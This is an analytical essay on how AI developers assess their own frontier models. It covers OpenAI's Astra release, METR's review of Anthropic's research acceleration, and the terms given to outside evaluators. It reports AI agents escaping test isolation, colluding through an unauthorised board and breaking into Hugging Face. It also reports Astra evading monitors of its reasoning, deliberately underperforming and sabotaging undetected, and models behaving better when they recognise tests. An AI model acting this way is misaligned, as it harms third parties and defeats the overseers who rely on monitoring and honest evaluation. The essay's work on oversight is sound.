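On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had Critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company promised to slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it also promised to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before release.

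OpenAI was already under pressure because another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It was holding back its largest planned run for longer, and restarted that run on 28 August.

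Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared the model Critical, on strong evidence. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them to run commands on the computer running it. In a similar attack on an operating system, it started as an ordinary user and gained full control. It also scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those problems in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra found and used two further flaws that nobody had reported.

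In the same post, OpenAI declared its safeguards good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of the time when testers tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, with the usual safeguards switched off, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI had also added systems to detect misuse and to stop the model if it exceeded its authority.

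The company released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At first it let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and it planned to give more defenders access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, also reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes committed sabotage undetected. These abilities weaken one of the layers of protection the company relied on. Outsiders might never have learned of them if OpenAI had not published the results.

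The framework had no standard for judging those layers. OpenAI had written in 2025 that, if a model became Critical, it would "halt further development" until it had specified what adequate safeguards would be. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had started the rewrite by the time of the release but had not published a new version. In one post, OpenAI in effect set the standard, found that it had met it and cleared the model for release. The safeguards may well have been adequate, but no reader could tell whether a refusal rate of 85% would also have been enough, or whether OpenAI would have delayed the release at that rate.

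### Decisions that cost the developer money

OpenAI then shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September. In OpenAI's own tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it had permission to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's safeguards from the first research to public release.

This decision went against OpenAI's immediate commercial interest. So did the summer's pauses, which the company said had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Its new monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The release of Astra partly went against that interest, since OpenAI accepted restrictions but still got its product to market. Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's reading of the cybersecurity rule both made it easier to keep releasing models.

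In late November 2026, soon after its shares began trading, Anthropic decided to delay the first stage of training its next models from November to January, or later if it was still not satisfied, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that no incident or specific concern had prompted the delay, and that the company would use the time to improve its security and alignment standards. It moved dozens of employees to this work. The share price was up 8%, so investors do not seem to have expected large losses from the delay, although other news may have affected the price.

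These decisions show that developers don't always approve their own products, but they are weaker evidence on whether developers stop early enough. In the economic model, the developer's cut-off was 5% and society's was 1%. A rejection at 6% would prove that the developer had a limit, but not that the limit was low enough.

Self-interest can also explain some of the caution. A model that exceeds its instructions may damage a customer's systems, and after the Hugging Face attack another break-in would have hurt OpenAI badly. Chemical companies likewise prevented accidents at their own plants better than they reduced pollution. A better test would be a developer's decision to give up a profitable model that endangered only strangers, when no recent scandal had made the developer careful. Developers may have made such decisions without announcing them, but none of these cases is a clear example.

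### The developers' case for deciding themselves

Developers know their own models best, but that is a better reason for letting them run the tests than for letting them decide what the results justify. Their staff can test a model repeatedly during training, while there is still time to change it. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* gives this as an advantage of in-house testing, on which the industry still largely relies. Even Gallagher grants that there was a reasonable case for letting developers lead, because they had the deepest technical understanding and conventional regulation could not keep up. But whether a model that refuses 91.5% of dangerous requests is safe enough depends partly on how much risk people should have to bear, and engineers have no special authority on that.

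A developer needs the authority to stop a model without outside approval, because no outside committee could act quickly enough in an emergency. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes when its monitors detect something worrying. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and the staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A release can usually wait, though delay has drawbacks for other people as well as the developer. In August OpenAI argued that models like Astra should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, and a long outside review would delay that help.

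Developers also have good reasons to keep some results secret. A full account of how Astra broke out of a browser would help criminals until the browser's makers fixed the flaw, and rivals could learn from details of how a company trains its models. A reviewer could still read this material under a duty of confidentiality, as the FAA does with aircraft designs. A government would also be a better judge than a developer of the danger of nuclear weapons development, which OpenAI acknowledges nobody can fully study without classified information.

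The hardest argument to answer is that the tests are still immature. OpenAI regards any single measurement of a model as a lower limit on what the model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. Some tests reward the wrong behaviour. Kumari reports Anthropic's warning that a model could score well by refusing every question about suicide, even though a person in distress may need a sympathetic answer and directions to human help. Companies increasingly use AI models to grade the answers, and these may favour models from the same developer. In aviation and nuclear power, companies present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but treats the rigour of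 aviation and nuclear safety cases as a goal to work towards.

If nobody knows which tests are right, a law that prescribed tests now might force every developer to use bad ones. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead. But uncertainty about the tests is also a reason to distrust a developer's reassuring conclusion, because it leaves more room for the pressure Karnofsky described to influence that conclusion. Technologists also don't have to work for the company they judge. Gallagher points out that in the United States a private board of experts writes the accounting standards for public companies, under the supervision of a federal regulator.

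## What outsiders found when they checked AI developers' conclusions

In 2026, a few outsiders got enough access to AI developers to reach their own conclusions on questions the developers had already answered about themselves. The most thorough check concerned how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

### Anthropic's early warning

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster but did not yet believe that AI had doubled its pace, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports. It rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary that shares the report's title,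 notes that the company was less confident in this rating than before. Its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests, so those tests could no longer measure further improvement.

A factor of two matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubled rate of progress. Rodriguez explains the fear behind this threshold in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). Each model could help produce the next one sooner, leaving people less time to check that a model is safe before it starts work on its successor. Before reaching the threshold, Anthropic plans to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development and to make its models harder to steal.

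Anthropic's finding that no model had crossed the threshold also exempted it from the outside examination that its policy would otherwise have required for a significantly redacted report, but it invited METR to examine its conclusions anyway. METR worked on its examination from 12 August to 29 October and published two documents on 5 November, covering different periods. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines what Anthropic concluded in August about the models it had on 15 July. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how fast the company was improving its models by the autumn.

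For the review, METR read both the public and private versions of the risk report, along with a large amount of other unpublished data. It agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". According to an Associated Press story carried by KSL, METR also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

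METR said only that a crossing was "plausible", not that Anthropic had got the answer wrong, and both sides agreed that no disaster was close. How serious the disagreement is depends on what the threshold is for. If crossing it meant that a disaster was close, a company could reasonably wait for strong evidence before declaring it crossed. But if the threshold is meant as an early warning, it should take effect before anyone is sure, and a plausible crossing in July was already a reason to act.

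### How METR estimated the acceleration

METR's main estimate uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic maintains. The index combines scores from many tests into a single number, so that people can compare models that did not all take the same tests. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's models improved on the index before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

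The result depends on which models are plotted. Anthropic had three recent unreleased models that were better than anything the public had seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training them between July and October. In its system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR explained that its figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

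Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic had made one sudden jump, with its Mythos model, and had otherwise improved at the old rate. He doubted that argument but thought it defensible until evidence from the internal models ruled it out. An outsider without access to those models could therefore have reasoned carefully and still reached a more reassuring conclusion than METR did. This supports Vermeule's point that insiders often know more, but it also shows that a developer can share that knowledge with outsiders.

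The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in fitting the lines, so METR also gave a broader judgment. Most of the staff on the project thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This judgment applied only to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. Some team members disagreed with it.

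METR listed reasons the estimate might be too high. The index favours tasks that are easy to verify, and AI may be improving more slowly at vaguer ones. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. On the other hand, some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models are in practice.

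All these figures are for the autumn. Anthropic's August report covered models up to 15 July, when two of the three unreleased models did not yet exist. The estimate of 1.9 is therefore not enough to show that Anthropic was wrong in August, which is why METR's separate review of the July models matters.

### How much of it was due to AI

A faster pace would not count towards Anthropic's threshold if it came entirely from hiring more researchers or buying more chips. METR was confident that computing power did not explain the acceleration, because the amount Anthropic used for training had not started to grow faster. According to Rodriguez, new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but it stressed that this number was very uncertain.

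That guess makes the two sides' conclusions less contradictory than they look. If the pace was 1 before October 2025 and is 1.9 now, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI adds 0.72 and the pace without it would be 1.18. Research would be going about 1.6 times as fast as it would without AI, still less than double. (The calculation ignores whatever AI contributed before October 2025, so the real ratio is probably higher.) In August, Anthropic compared its research with what it would have been without AI, while METR's 1.9 is relative to the earlier pace. Anthropic's threshold requires that the pace has doubled and that automation is a large part of the reason, so the company could come close to meeting it even though AI alone had not doubled the pace.

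Anthropic's employees thought AI helped them far more than this. In informal Slack polls, those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People had given them with little thought, and a company does not speed up twelvefold when each employee writes code or analyses data twelve times as fast, because employees may still have to wait for experiments to finish or for managers to decide what to try next.

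In July, a METR researcher used public information to estimate how much coding agents had increased a researcher's output. Anthropic had disclosed that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before, then applied several standard economic models of how coding combines with other work. All of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed, and he noted that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had. Even if he was right, doubling a researcher's output does not necessarily double the pace of progress, which also depends on computing power.

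METR had not expected to find a large acceleration, because research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out and because progress had depended on ever more computing power. Mowshowitz criticises the team for being surprised, since Anthropic had been warning people for months. But the finding is more credible because it went against the team's expectations.

### How far Anthropic came to agree

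Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied on the day METR published. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, although it was hard to tell exactly how much. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

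Part of the answer came four days later in the system card for Mythos 5.2, where Anthropic's estimate of 1.88 almost matched METR's. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both estimates rest on Anthropic's data and index. If the index exaggerates recent progress, both figures are too high. Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations about reviewers who share a developer's blind spots apply here, although METR also considered other evidence, such as interviews and records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models.

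By then the two sides agreed much more on the number than on its consequences. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the project as her colleagues' work, concluded from their assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic did not accept this in the card, but said in its share prospectus the next day that the threshold had been met.

The evidence doesn't settle whether METR caused this change. Zinner notes that Anthropic had already warned in an earlier version of the prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR had been discussing the data with Anthropic's researchers since August, so each side may have influenced the other. Preparing the prospectus could also have been enough to force the change, because investors in the United States can sue over a misleading prospectus, whereas nobody had a comparable claim against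 Anthropic over the wording of a risk report.

### What Anthropic removed

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had a redaction right, which is a contractual right to remove information from an outsider's report before publication. It covered anything not already public. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. The findings did depend on the removed material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the estimate that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration.

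The redactions also affected the most worrying part of the assessment. METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months, which means the acceleration could continue. But METR was not confident, because its view of these obstacles had changed several times as it received more detailed information. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the obstacles, so readers cannot judge the evidence for themselves.

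Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. McCandlish added that the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might give rivals "a road map" and worsen the danger METR was worried about. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He thought the company had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

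The safety argument for the redactions is good, because if a particular use of AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, describing it in public could double the pace elsewhere. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and a company with both motives cannot easily tell how much each influences what it redacts.

METR admitted that the public now has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". The loss is more serious because much of the missing evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to fit it together. If the evidence had all pointed one way, readers could reasonably take METR's word for it, but when experts have to weigh conflicting evidence, it helps to know what they saw. METR did publish a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

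Some checks can be published with less removed. In May 2026 METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the danger that AI agents might escape their developers' control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from some exceptions it noted, none of the companies had removed anything important to the report's conclusions. Companies probably find it easier to be open about how their agents misbehave than about how they train their models, because rivals gain less from learning about the misbehavior.

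Others could check METR's work without publishing the secrets. In Gujarat, engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings. Similarly, a second evaluator bound by the same duty of confidentiality could read the full 100 pages. Mowshowitz favours the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress should subpoena Anthropic. Legislators might not understand the data as well as another evaluator would, but Anthropic could not choose them.

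METR also saw only part of the evidence. It conducted about 15 interviews, within an agreed scope that excluded particularly sensitive subjects, and Anthropic refused a small number of its requests for data. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data for it and commented on its analysis. It considered them the company's best-informed people on this question, and their help was presumably indispensable. But an evaluator who learns about a company mainly from two of its employees will struggle to notice what neither of them knows or mentions.

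### Earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR reviewed three of Anthropic's assessments before November 2026. Two were about sabotage (harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative), and one was about automated research.

In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the conclusion, though not with every step of the argument. METR agreed again in its March 2026 review of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, using its own measurements of the model and Anthropic's unpublished evidence.

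In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was also a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. This time METR was not persuaded, and wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR was criticizing the argument, and the conclusion could still be true.

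| METR's review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Risk very low but not negligible | Agreed, with objections to parts of the argument |
| March 2026: sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Risk very low but not negligible | Agreed, with some objections |
| May 2026: automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Risk very low | Argument did not adequately support the conclusion |
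| November 2026: automated research by models up to 15 July | Risk low, threshold not crossed | Risk low, but plausible that the threshold had been crossed |

METR twice objected to Anthropic's reasoning or its reading of a threshold, both times because it thought the company had been too ready to draw a conclusion in its own favour. It never told Anthropic that a model was too dangerous to release. If they had differed only because of random errors, METR should sometimes have thought Anthropic too pessimistic. But two disagreements are far too few to establish a pattern, and METR, which was founded to look for dangers in AI, may be inclined to see them.

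The reviews changed what Anthropic wrote. After METR examined the February 2026 version of the sabotage report, Anthropic sent it a revised version on 3 March, and METR (2026) reviewed that too. METR published both reviews, with an appendix on how they differed, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revised version. METR and Anthropic followed much the same procedure with the report on automated research. An auditor who sees a draft can therefore improve the argument for a decision, and may find that the argument cannot be fixed.

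All four reviews came too late to affect the decisions they examined. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, for example, and METR published its review of the sabotage report on 12 March. The July models had existed for more than three months when METR suggested that they might have crossed the threshold. If they had, Anthropic spent those months without the official warning meant to prompt stronger precautions, although it may have been strengthening its precautions anyway.

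### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face allows a different kind of comparison, because nobody disputes that it happened. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with a large number of AI agents, and between 11 and 13 July some of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.

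Hugging Face, the victim, announced the attack four days before OpenAI realised that it was responsible. OpenAI had the agents, their records and the staff who had designed the test, but it had less reason to look. Hugging Face needed no special access to learn that somebody had broken in. In Shavell's model, appeal courts benefit from a similar asymmetry because the people who suffer from a mistake are often the first to know about it. But in most of the cases that worry AI researchers, the victims would have no system that records the harm as it begins.

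On 26 August, OpenAI published its account together with outside investigations by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may be acting against their developers' wishes. METR's *Featured Research* describes the organisation's work as a brief independent investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which the test was supposed to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

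The developer and the outsiders agreed on the main facts. Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) gives the same numbers of agents in its summary of the reports. This agreement was easier to reach than the agreement about research at Anthropic, because investigators can count agents and messages in a record, as long as the record is complete.

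METR also tried to explain why the agents did it. METR thought they had mainly wanted to understand how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers to the test. If so, hiding the answers more securely would do little to prevent another attack. But this explanation is less certain than a count, because investigators have to infer a model's purposes largely from what it writes while it works. OpenAI itself reported a week later that its newer model, Astra, had become better at controlling such writing.

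These investigations gave the public a description of the event from people who had not caused it, so those outside OpenAI did not have to rely on the company's own explanation of why its safeguards failed. The investigations could not have prompted OpenAI's first response, because the company had announced its pause in training eight days earlier.

### Cases that the developers chose

Jenkins could study how the House of Representatives judged its own elections because he had 601 disputes to count. There are only a handful of comparisons between AI developers' conclusions and those of outsiders. Most involve the same developer, and METR took part in all of them. If METR tends to overlook some kind of problem, it has probably done so in each review.

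The developers also decided when to let outsiders in. McCandlish says that Anthropic began the process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating, so it did not wait until it was sure of a favorable answer. But another company that feared an embarrassing answer could have invited nobody. xAI, for example, was not among the four participants in METR's pilot study. We therefore cannot use the rate of agreement between METR and Anthropic to estimate how often developers in general judge themselves correctly, and it is probably higher than the rate for the whole industry.

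METR has some protection against the pressures that affected the auditors in Gujarat, because it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments. But developers give it access to their models and free use of them, which it also needs for its other research. An evaluator that offended a developer might lose both. The November findings suggest that METR was willing to take that risk with Anthropic, at least while Anthropic's chief executive was publicly praising outside evaluation.

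The hardest problem, which even a large and representative sample would not solve, is that nobody knows the right answer to most of these questions. METR and Anthropic agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The fact that no catastrophe followed does little to confirm this, because even if the risk had been 5%, which few people would call low, there would most likely have been none. Where the two disagreed about the threshold, METR may have been the one that was wrong.

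Simpler claims can also be false. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that for eleven months, until April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on 133 million contractor chats. The company had not noticed the gap earlier and had to revise its assessment of that risk retroactively. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits the company for revealing such things when it did not have to. An outsider with access to the right records could have found the mistake in an afternoon by checking whether the filters were running.

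Forecasts could provide similar tests for the harder questions. The material Anthropic shared with METR included its predictions of how a future model would score. If developers and evaluators both recorded such predictions before each training run and published them once the model was out, people could eventually count how often each side's predictions were closer.

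## Evaluators admitted by AI developers

METR could check Anthropic's conclusions in November 2026 because Anthropic had opened its records and let METR interview its staff. Outside testers had rarely had this much access. A developer usually let them test a model shortly before release, then decided what they could publish about it.

### A few weeks with a nearly finished model

METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023. It said it could not judge the model reliably without testing the final version and training the model further to bring out hidden abilities, and it could do neither. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as a pilot of informal procedures. METR wanted formal arrangements with guaranteed access but did not yet have any.

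Access improved over the next two years. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that some testers tried GPT-5 both with and without its safeguards. Others could read the model's written reasoning, where they might catch it deliberately doing badly on a test. Testing time remained short and could range from less than a week to more than 20 working days, depending on the developer and the model.

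OpenAI sometimes asked outsiders to criticise its methods instead of having them run their own tests. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI retrained a copy to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Few organisations outside the large developers could repeat that experiment, so outside assessors reviewed the method and the results. OpenAI changed the experiment in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting the others.

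OpenAI controlled what its testers could publish. It attached excerpts from its contracts to the same post, and one of them required testers to get written approval before publishing anything. The contract and whatever testers discovered by using an unreleased model were confidential. OpenAI said that it reviewed reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and it approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and others. But a tester who thought a model too dangerous to release would have needed OpenAI's permission to warn the public before its release.

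OpenAI also offers to pay all its assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. OpenAI says payment never depends on the result. That removes the most direct reason to be lenient, but an assessor may still hope the developer will hire it again, as the auditors in Gujarat presumably did.

By 2026 evaluators had more reasons to think that short tests of a finished model were not enough. Apollo Research (2026), which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, warned that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. It argued that evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. Testing before release also comes too late to prevent harm a model does while it is still inside the company. An essay from January 2025, listed in METR's *Updates*, makes this argument. The unreleased model that broke into Hugging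 Face eighteen months later is an example of such harm.

OpenAI tried a closer arrangement between 21 July and 11 August 2026, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI had them escorted on site, and the devices it lent them stayed in the building. They found several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact that too, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

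### Anthropic's three tiers

On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems, records or staff. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Fearing for their trade secrets, both companies then sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic later became more open.

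Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Evaluators in its first tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. Evaluators in the third tier, which only METR has reached, publish under similar terms but have roughly the access of an employee.

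Six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic, company laptops and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The METR employees are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged communications or the design of the models' neural networks.

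The architecture is the only one of these that bears much on what a model might do. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other developers, but that the company generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. As a further precaution, METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

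Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly call a redaction unjustified as long as it does not reveal what was removed. These terms are much better than those OpenAI's testers had in 2025. But Anthropic regards details of its training and computing power as trade secrets, and the November redactions showed that a narrow category can contain the most important evidence.

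Anthropic says that evaluators should have real expertise, deep access, freedom to publish and no financial or operational dependence on the company. SecureBio does not meet the standard for freedom to publish while it remains in the first tier. Anthropic says its partnerships with evaluators other than METR are at an early stage, and it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

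### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, each of which has a different task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of "deep access" to internal models and systems, which can include source code, training data and conversations with researchers.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Time | What it can publish |
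|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, with a team of six | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | No announced length | Findings, subject to redactions |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
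| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | No announced length | Lessons and findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Apollo's role is the most clearly defined. It will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether demanding tests can provoke them to try, whether they have tried during internal use, and whether someone reading their reasoning could tell. METR will examine a single training run, within which it can set its own priorities. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this was narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October. The two have preliminarily agreed on a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not agreed on the assessment's scope.

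OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

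The rules on talking to staff are stricter. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions.

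An employee may be misinformed or repeating a rumour, so it is reasonable to require confirmation, as a journalist would. But an employee is most useful to an outsider when the records are incomplete or misleading, which is when Apollo would find independent confirmation hardest. The rule about unapproved employees may do more harm. Someone with a worrying story would know that Apollo had to alert their employer before hearing it, and might keep quiet. METR's October proposal to developers would avoid this problem by allowing private interviews with staff.

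### Altman's promise of employee-like access

Altman had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but critics immediately said that OpenAI's agreements fell short of this. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. She adds that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

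Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired agreed with her. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week at the company he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why anyone was still negotiating for access when Altman had already publicly promised it, and nobody had a good answer.

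OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can ask OpenAI for statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging important safety claims.

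The three researchers had a grievance, since OpenAI had fired them, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside safety collaboration. But they knew what the company's employees can normally see, and the published terms independently support their account. "Employee-like" is a loose phrase, since no ordinary employee sees everything, but METR had given it a reasonable meaning in October. For experiments on unreleased models, METR wanted roughly the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have. An employee studying alignment at OpenAI could also message a colleague without asking whether that colleague was on a list.

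OpenAI fairly defends the agreements as a first step, but its reply does not show that they keep the promise. According to Mowshowitz, none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. Such an arrangement would therefore not have helped resolve the dispute over whether releasing GPT-5.3-Codex broke the Preparedness Framework.

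### Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic likens its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Regulators do this because a large bank understands its own risks better than any outside observer can. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect. The table compares both developers' arrangements with the examination of a large American bank.

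| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | Examiners at a large bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which often approves individual team members too | The regulator |
| Who pays? | METR's donors, though developers give it free use of models | OpenAI's practice is to offer payment; METR does not accept it | Often the banks, through compulsory fees |
| Who sets the scope? | METR, outside the areas Anthropic keeps off limits | Each assessor and OpenAI, by agreement | The regulator, within its legal powers |
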